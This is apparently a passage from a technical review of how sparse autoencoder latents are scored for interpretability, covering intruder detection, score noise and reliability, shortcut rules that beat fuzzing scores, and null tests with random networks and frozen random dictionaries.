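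A high score does not show that a latent is monosemantic, even if the explanation is accurate. The "buffer" latent scored 0.93 with an explanation that listed protective barriers, enthusiasts and a television show. These have little in common except a few letters, so the latent is not monosemantic. The score shows only that its activity is easy to describe. Puri and colleagues accept this deliberately. Their framework allows a latent to respond to several unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all.

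*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) independently tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL were active on all the text that GPT-4's explanations picked out and on no other text. It found that even the most confident explanations were far from accurate.

### Scoring without an explanation

Some latents might have a meaning that people can recognise but not easily put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore evaluate latents without explaining them. In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't belong, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Four passages activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Each of the four has its active tokens marked, while the intruder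 has a similar number of random tokens marked.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% of the time when the active passages came from the highest activation deciles. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test. Its scores across latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though it tended to find latents less interpretable than the humans did. The linear correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude's intruder scores, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, the older scores. Part of this advantage must come from the humans and the model doing the same task. The human sample is also small, and the human judges were the researchers who designed the test.

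Unlike an explanation score, intruder detection penalises a latent with several unrelated meanings. If a latent has two equally common meanings, half of the draws will contain three active passages with one meaning and one with the other, so the judge has to choose between that one and the intruder. But intruder detection has the same weakness as detection with random counterexamples. If four passages contain "don't stop" and the fifth is about gardening, the judge can find the intruder without knowing whether the latent activates only when "don't" is present.

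Paulo and Belrose also used intruders to test whether a latent's activation strength carries meaning. They gave the judge five passages that all activated the same latent, one of them from a different decile of activation strength. If latents only indicated whether a concept was present, the judge would have to guess and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. Most latents therefore can't be both monosemantic and purely on or off, which complicates the argument that a yes-or-no prediction is enough.

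Their alternative, example embedding, needs less compute and replaces the explanation with other passages. A small model turns passages into vectors, and the test checks whether a passage that activates the latent is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. It worked poorly, with AUROC mostly near 0.5, rising to between 0.64 and 0.70 for passages from the highest decile. Its correlation with human intruder detection was 0.48. The small model represents the general topic of a passage and largely ignores which token activated the latent.

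### Using human labels

Vision researchers can also compare latents with existing labels, because large image collections already come with detailed ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs on the activations of two vision models and looked for the latent that best matched each label. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision and recall, so a latent that responds to every bird gets a low score for detecting spotted breasts.

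A single label may correspond to several latents, for example if different latents respond to different kinds of spotted bird. Klotz and colleagues also match each label to a group of up to three latents. They pick the latent that best matches the label, set aside the images it covers, and look for another that covers the rest. The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. These groups matched the labels better than single latents did.

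A latent could still match a label by accident, for example by responding to water in photographs of birds with webbed feet. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled attribute or object. If the group for spotted breasts is correctly matched, it should switch on when the generator adds spots and switch off when the generator removes them.

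Both measures dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, and the score on the image pairs fell almost to zero. The same SAEs did not always score best on both measures. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the better matches in the larger dictionaries were apparently coincidences.

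This method needs neither an explainer nor a judge. Klotz and colleagues start from a human concept and check whether the SAE has latents for it, whereas an explanation score measures whether a given latent has a describable meaning. A latent for an unlabelled concept therefore has no effect on their result, however clear its meaning, and errors in the labels limit how good any match can be.

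## How scores differ between architectures and how much of the difference is noise

Researchers use explanation scores to check whether a design that reconstructs activations better also has latents that are easier to understand. Most comparisons have found little difference between designs. Either the designs are about equally interpretable, or the scores vary too much for other reasons to show a difference.

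### Comparisons between designs

Early comparisons relied partly on human raters. In a blind comparison for the paper that introduced gated SAEs, raters found latents from gated and ReLU SAEs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs similarly interpretable by both human ratings and automated scores, and concluded that JumpReLU's better reconstruction had not made its latents less interpretable.

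Rating latents by hand is slow, so human studies can usually rule out a large difference but not a modest one. If raters find half of all latents interpretable, a study with 50 latents per design measures the difference between two designs to within about 20 percentage points. With 200 latents per design, the margin is still about 10 points.

Automated scores cover far more latents. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0s from 20 to 1,000. They remark that explanation scores often do not distinguish designs clearly, and Matryoshka's advantages and ReLU's clearest weaknesses were on other metrics. Width and sparsity affected the scores more consistently. Scores generally rose with width for every design, and sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret.

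Even the effect of width may depend on how researchers compute the score. Chanin ran SAEBench's version of the score on two public JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.839, and the one with about 16,000 averaged 0.820. But van der Ben and colleagues report that Puri and colleagues, using their own measures, found lower scores for wider SAEs.

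Gao and colleagues had already found that as they allowed more active latents, explanations based on word patterns got worse, while probes that predict a label from a single latent did better until L0 became very high. A low L0 can therefore raise an SAE's explanation score while its latents match known concepts less well. The score may rise even when L0 is too low for the SAE to learn the right directions, as happened in the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

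A comparison between designs therefore has to hold L0 constant or, better, cover a range of L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design with L0s between 20 and 200, because many of their metrics are strongly correlated with sparsity. But matching L0 can hide an indirect benefit of a better frontier. If gated SAEs need half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for the same loss recovered, a researcher who needs that fidelity can choose a sparser gated SAE, whose latents may be easier to explain.

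### Repeating the evaluation on one SAE

Chanin measured how large a difference in score has to be to be distinguishable from noise. Chanin's audit tests six SAEBench metrics against the five properties of a good proxy introduced at the start.

To test whether scores repeat, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, using a different random seed each time. The explanation scores had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. Since the SAE never changed, all of this variation was noise. If two equally good SAEs get one run each, their scores should differ by more than

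$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\,\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

only 5% of the time. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 rather than the familiar 1.96, to allow for the fact that $s$ is an estimate from only five runs. The smallest reliable difference is therefore 0.016.

Each run scored a fresh random sample of 1,000 latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so most of the noise had come from the choice of latents. The reduction was smaller or absent for three other SAEs in the audit. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.004 for an average over 1,000 latents implies about $0.004\times\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.13, for one latent, which is nearly two of the 14 passages in the test.

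### Telling SAEs apart during training

A score can be repeatable and still fail to distinguish between different SAEs. To test for this, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents) and evaluated them at 27 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Explanation scores rose throughout, as a good proxy should, but they separated the four SAEs much less clearly than reconstruction error did.

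Chanin summarises this as a signal-to-noise ratio, the spread of the four SAEs' average scores divided by how much one SAE's score typically fluctuates between checkpoints.

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| Rise in the model's loss | 8.4 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 |
| Explanation score | 1.8 |

If the true differences and the jitter both follow normal distributions, the explanation score, with a ratio of 1.8, puts a randomly chosen pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. The squared error does so about 98% of the time. Chanin calls picking a winner from a single checkpoint roughly a coin flip for metrics with a ratio of 2 or less, which is too harsh for the explanation score.

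Noise is a bigger problem when SAEs differ only slightly, as they usually do when someone is tuning a design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in how many inner dictionaries each training step used, with three random seeds per variant. The variance of each metric then splits into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints.

For the explanation score, the variant accounted for 16% of the variance, the seed for 11% and changes between checkpoints for 72%. Noise alone would give the variant a share above 10% about 2% of the time and above 20% less than 0.1% of the time, so 16% is weak evidence of a real difference. The checkpoint share includes real improvement during training, which makes the variant's share look smaller. Squared error ranked the four variants in the same order for all three seeds, but the variant with the best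 explanation score was not the same for every seed.

SAEBench's metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. The average was 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants, which were more alike. Someone who tries several metrics on similar SAEs will therefore often find at least one that favours the variant they prefer.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

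Chanin could not test whether explanation scores track true quality, because synthetic features have no verbal meaning. Another metric in the audit, spurious correlation removal, failed this test even though it was fairly repeatable, with noise of about 4% of its value at the usual setting. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. At a setting that deletes 500 latents, SAEs that better matched the true features tended to score lower. Low noise in explanation scores therefore doesn't show that they track true quality.

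Explanation scores cannot detect whether a latent's decoder direction is correct, as one of the audit's controls shows. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, so that every latent fired on the same text as before but added the wrong direction to the output. The explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the score on RAVEL, which tests editing single facts, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

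An explanation score depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Much of the advantage of gated and TopK SAEs over ReLU SAEs came from learning better directions. But a better decoder can't raise the explanation score unless the encoder also changes, which may be one reason these designs score so similarly.

### Changing the text, the examples, the explainer and the wording

Chanin's seeds change the random choices within one evaluation pipeline, but papers also differ in the text, passages and language models they use. Van der Ben and colleagues varied these one at a time for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores.

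The researchers used four text collections: the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. For each latent, they made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini wrote explanations, and Gemini Flash scored each explanation and three paraphrases of it.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

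$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means that every latent's score stays the same, and an ICC of 0 means that a latent's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in another. By the convention the researchers follow, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Estimates can be slightly negative if scores vary more within latents than between them.

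The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

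Rewording an explanation hardly affected simulation and detection scores, and changing the explainer affected detection only moderately. Changing the passages had a large effect on every score. For one latent, five draws of passages led to nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so differences in the explanations did not cause the variation. The latent's detection score was 0.65 in all five draws.

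Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the chance level of 0.5, so there was little signal to reproduce. These low scores may be specific to this implementation, since Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score did.

The choice of passages also determined which latents looked most interpretable. On Pythia, the top ten latents by detection score in one draw of passages shared, on average, less than one latent with the top ten in another. For simulation, the overlap was no greater than chance. When only the wording changed, seven of the top ten stayed the same for simulation and nine for detection. Using one draw to choose the "most interpretable" latents for closer study therefore gives a largely random selection.

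### Why averages can be stable when single latents are not

The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Chanin found that the average score over many latents repeats to within half a percent, while van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores of individual latents barely repeat at all.

Suppose the true scores of latents have a standard deviation of 0.09, and repeated scores of a single latent also have a standard deviation of 0.09. The ICC is then 0.5, the border of "poor". The average over 1,000 randomly chosen latents has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09^2+0.09^2}/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.004, which is what Chanin observed. If errors are independent, the average can be precise even when the ICC is zero.

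A low ICC can also mean that the latents differ little. In the experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, the detection test for each latent had ten active and ten inactive passages, so one more correct answer raised the score by 0.05. The average score on Pythia was about 0.62. If the scorer rejected every inactive passage and accepted each active one with the same probability for every latent, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 by chance alone. The actual standard deviation within a draw was 0.05 to 0.06. The test was too short to show whether some latents were easier to explain than others.

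More passages would help. If a score has an ICC of $\rho$ for one draw, the average over $m$ draws has a reliability of

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For detection on Pythia, $\rho$ is 0.18, so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws. On Apertus, it would take about 40.

Averaging over latents removes errors only if the errors are independent. The average scores for the five draws show that the errors were independent for detection but not for simulation.

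| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws, but it would have varied by only about 0.02 if each latent's passages were an independent random sample. The averages also followed almost the same pattern on both models, as did those for purity, so something must have affected all latents in a draw at once. The same random seed may have picked the same positions from every latent's ranked list of passages, in which case part of the apparent effect of the draw is an artefact of this experiment. This would not explain the reshuffled rankings, because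 adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

SAEBench's explanation score is a form of detection, so Chanin's stable average is consistent with the steady detection columns. But the threshold of 0.016 applies only within one pipeline. On Pythia, the average detection score for the same SAE ranged from 0.655 on the Pile to 0.688 on GitHub code, so changing the text alone can shift the score by more than many of the differences between architectures.

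### Does the pipeline matter more than the architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the pipeline together account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's architecture does. They compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs on each model and divided the variance among the five sources they had varied. According to their table, architecture accounted for at most 3% of the variance for every score and model except detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The text collection and the draw of examples together accounted for 63% to 88% of the variance in simulation, detection and purity scores.

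These shares understate how much architecture matters when comparing averages. An SAE's latents have no counterparts in another SAE, so architecture can only show up as a difference between averages. The shares for the other sources appear to include variation in individual latents' scores, most of which cancels in an average. On Pythia, architecture mattered about as much as the pipeline when measured by the range of average detection scores, which was 0.021 across the three architectures, 0.018 across the five draws and 0.033 across the four text collections.

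The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences between designs, as Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. With about 250 latents per SAE, the margin of error for the difference between two average scores on Pythia is about 0.02 for detection and 0.06 for simulation.

Each model had only one SAE per design, so any effect of architecture is mixed up with the effects of training and sparsity. The sparsity figures for Apertus imply that the ReLU SAE had about 4,100 active latents per token, roughly the number of dimensions in the activation, while the other two SAEs had about 160. The ReLU SAE was therefore hardly sparse, yet its average detection score was 0.618, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE's 0.619. The gap in sparsity makes this a poor test of architecture, but the similar scores suggest that the detection score is insensitive to a sparsity difference far larger than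 those between most competing designs.

The BatchTopK SAE on Apertus had a much higher average score, 0.700, but the same SAE averaged 0.617 in the experiment on explainers, which used the same text collection, explainer and scorer. The two experiments may have sampled different latents, including some with too few activating passages for a full test. The gap between designs was no larger than the gap between these two evaluations of one SAE, which supports the researchers' warning.

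Part of the text collection's effect on scores is legitimate. A latent for assembly language, for example, should be easier to explain from GitHub code than from Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. But this comparison changed the example passages as well as the type of text, and the draws show how much the examples alone can affect scores. The choice of text also affects which latents researchers can score, since 258 of the sampled Pythia latents fired on the Pile but only 215 fired on Wikipedia.

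The paper's conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Scores from papers that used different pipelines are not comparable unless the gap between them is large. Within one paper, researchers can use the same text, explainer and rules for choosing passages for every SAE, which cancels out much of the effect of these choices. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report all of these choices, along with at least one measure of how stable the scores are.

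### Is a gap of 0.01 real?

Suppose a paper reports SAEBench explanation scores of 0.845 for SAE A and 0.835 for SAE B. The two SAEs have the same width and L0, and each was scored in one run on 1,000 latents.

The gap is below the threshold of 0.016. It is 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, $0.004\times\sqrt{2}$, and two equally good SAEs would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. Chanin found a gap of 0.008 between the average of the new runs and the published score for the same SAE. Comparing all seven designs in SAEBench would give 21 pairs, and about one of them should exceed the 0.016 threshold by chance.

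Repeating the evaluation reduces this noise. For $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives 0.009 for three runs and 0.006 for five. (Chanin quotes smaller multiples of $s$ for both cases, but they do not follow from this formula.) If the gap is still 0.01 after five runs each, SAE A probably has the higher score in this pipeline. The language model fees for all the audit's repeated explanation scores came to only about $30.

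They still say nothing about whether A's *design* is better, because each design has been trained only once. Suppose the researchers train each design three times and average several evaluations of every SAE. These scores are invented:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design A | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Design B | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.835 |

The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.007. With three seeds per design, the gap would have to exceed $2.78\times0.007\times\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.016, to be distinguishable from seed noise, so a gap of 0.01 is too small. Ten seeds per design would lower the threshold to about 0.007 if the standard deviation stayed the same. Training the extra SAEs would take far longer than repeating the evaluations. Each SAE in Chanin's Matryoshka experiment took about three hours on a high-end graphics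 card, and the ones trained for longer took about twelve.

Even a gap that passed this test would be small. With 14 passages per latent, a gap of 0.01 means one more correct judgement for every seven latents.

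## High scores from explanation-free rules, random networks and random dictionaries

Repeating an evaluation shows how precise a score is, but not what it measures. A null test computes the same score for something that lacks the property of interest. If that score is as high as the score for what is being evaluated, a high score isn't evidence of the property.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ be the claim that an SAE has some property and $s$ the observation that it scored above 0.8:

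$$\frac{P(H\mid s)}{P(\text{not }H\mid s)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(s\mid H)}{P(s\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose 90% of SAEs with the property score above 0.8, and so do 85% of those without it. A score above 0.8 should then raise a 50% estimate that an SAE has the property to only 51%. If 10% of SAEs without the property scored that high, the same score would raise the estimate to 90%.

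A null test checks only whether a score depends on the property that the null lacks. The median detection score fell to 0.51 when Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer explanations of the wrong latents, so detection depends on the explanation. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions and the explanation score didn't change, so the score can't be evidence that those directions are correct.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

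A fuzzing score should show that the scorer used the explanation to judge the marked tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether one could get the same score or a better one without the explanation. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents with their explanations and keeps past scoring runs.

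For each latent, a run typically has twenty passages that activate it and five that don't. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and the pipeline crops them around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. Fuzzing marks the active tokens, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark. In the non-activating passages, the pipeline marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time. The marks therefore land in the same places in all of these passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

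A rule that outputs "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models given the explanation and the text averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code produced the runs. The inferred seed affects only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. Those passages averaged 3.6 marks each, so if the marks had fallen at random among 17 tokens, the centre token would have been marked about 21% of the time. The rule's accuracy would then be 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear.

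Counting the marks is a more reliable shortcut because it doesn't depend on the seed. The pipeline gives each inactive passage as many marks as the activating passages have active tokens, on average. In the activating passages, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation, which comes to 1.9 tokens per passage. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, and a rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

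| Test passages | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, 17 tokens | The centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, 17 tokens | The number of marks differs from that in inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 127 tokens | The number of marks differs from that in inactive passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with EleutherAI's current code, 32 tokens | The 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | not run |

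The centre rule scored only 0.552 on the Gemma passages, which are not cropped around the peak. That result comes from 27 runs on 12 latents. EleutherAI's current code no longer centres passages by default either, but it always marks the 25th token of an inactive passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that labels a passage inactive whenever its 25th token is marked would be right on 95.7% of activating passages and 100% of inactive ones, a balanced accuracy of about 98%.

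The same calculation limits what any rule based on marks can achieve. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of marks in active and inactive passages, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and every such rule then scores 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active one. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build the test.

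SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so these rules can't be applied there. But answering "none" to every passage scores about 71% without using an explanation.

### Position and order in simulation scores

Cropping also affects simulation. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations of the 500 latents.

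Suppose a latent is active only on the centre token in twenty passages, always at strength 1, and is inactive in five others. The rule predicts activity on the centre token of all 25 passages, so it gets 20 right and misses none. Across all 425 tokens, the correlation is 0.89. Real latents are also active on other tokens and at varying strengths, which lowers the score.

To remove the cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. For each of 49 latents, five windows contained an activation and five were usually random. The centre rule then scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.015.

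The main scorer in these tests was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of predefined answers instead of writing text. On the natural windows, it scored 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with an explanation of another latent. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. Both scorers clearly used the explanation. They scored higher on Neuronpedia's cropped passages (0.478 and 0.386), but both did worse there than the centre rule.

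A second cue comes from mixing passages that strongly activate a unit with random ones, as OpenAI did for neurons in GPT-2 XL. A scorer can do well on such a set by working out which passages are active, even if it has no idea which tokens are. Chen separates the two skills by splitting the score into two terms. Let $b$ be the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat b$ the same share for the predictions. Then

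$$r = \sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{b\,\hat b}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. A scorer that predicts one value for a whole passage has $\hat b=1$, so the first term is zero and its score can't exceed $\sqrt{b}$.

On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, this limit averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Knowing each passage's average exactly, and nothing about individual tokens, would therefore have been enough to beat GPT-4. No scorer knows these averages, but OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first, and a rule that predicted activity on only those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it can't have used this shortcut. On the natural windows, most of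 Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came from distinguishing tokens within passages.

### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

A shortcut can exist without a language model using it. The best direct evidence would come from passages where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and Chen found only 16 of these for each of three scorers. Eleven were active passages without a mark at the centre, and each scorer correctly accepted nine or ten. The other five were inactive passages with a mark at the centre, and every scorer rejected them all. The scorers were evidently not following the centre rule on these passages, though 16 are too few to detect an occasional influence.

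The number of marks is harder to rule out. Latents on which the counting rule did well also tended to get higher scores from the language models, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may have been influenced by the number of marks, or some latents may fire more sharply than others, which would make them easier for both the rule and the models.

Chen also checked whether cropping changes which latents look most interpretable. Jev's scores on cropped passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural windows and 0.51 with the centre rule's scores. By Chen's preregistered criterion, these correlations didn't show that the cue had distorted the ranking. The average score was lower on natural windows for 44 of the 49 latents, but those windows were also longer and a larger share of them were random.

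The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such data, which may end up mostly predicting where active tokens tend to be. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's cropped passages to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on latents it hadn't seen, and the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On natural windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

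A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that counts marks scores 0.97, though these results don't show that published fuzzing scores are wrong. Rerunning the scorer with a shuffled explanation is a more direct check than comparing its score with a rule's, because it tests the scorer that produced the number. Chen recommends reporting both.

### SAEs trained on random networks

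A latent may have nothing to do with what the language model learned, even when its explanation is accurate and the scorer uses that explanation properly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They compared five versions of each language model:

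- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix it came from;
- the same, except that the model kept its trained vectors for tokens;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The AUROC was similar for the trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. It was near 0.5 for the noise control, so fuzzing can detect latents with nothing to explain. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random networks than between either one and the control. SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

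The networks with matched noise resembled the trained model more than the network at initialisation did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The noise was scaled to match the trained weights, so those two null networks keep one product of training, the size of the weights.

The rise in the model's loss isn't a useful measure for a random network, because the network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes no meaningful difference.

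The high scores for random networks may be correct. A random network still gives each token its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers, so the activations keep much of the structure of the text. An SAE can learn a latent that fires on "buffer", and "the word 'buffer'" is then a correct explanation. The noise control removes this structure by giving "buffer" a different vector each time it appears.

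Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve the sparse structure of text or even add to it, and they use toy models to show that both are plausible. On this view, an SAE on a random network faithfully describes the little that the network does. The null test then doesn't undermine the explanation score as a measure of interpretability, but we can't infer from a high score that the model learned the feature in training.

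The size of the SAEs may explain why random networks did better in larger models. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for the smallest Pythia model has about 33,000 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 262,000, enough for several latents per token. Heap and colleagues also suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to classify. But varying the number of latents for a 160-million-parameter model didn't change their overall result.

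### A measure that does separate trained networks

If the SAEs on random networks mostly learn latents for single tokens, a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent should expose them. Heap and colleagues took the passages that most activated each latent and computed the entropy of its activation over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires only on "buffer" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits.

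In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The explanation score does not capture this difference, and may even be higher for simple latents, because a latent for one word is about the easiest kind to explain.

High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on tokens with no pattern. Entropy is informative only for latents that also have good explanations, and even then it can't distinguish an abstract concept from a list of loosely related words, so Heap and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

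Two earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the Pythia results, in which the smallest random networks scored relatively low and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

The other contrary result comes from the board-game study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, where SAEs extracted much more of the state of a chess game from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare. The choice of test probably matters as well. Whether there is a knight on F3 depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that recognises only the current move can't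 track it. A random network will therefore fail a test for facts that a network has to compute, but it can still get high explanation scores if its latents follow patterns that someone can describe.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. Besides the synthetic experiment, in which most designs recovered few of the known features, they compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines on real activations:

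- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL. The baseline scores for interpretability and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder.

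The table shows results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. The paper's main text gives the soft-frozen interpretability score as 0.88.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
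| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
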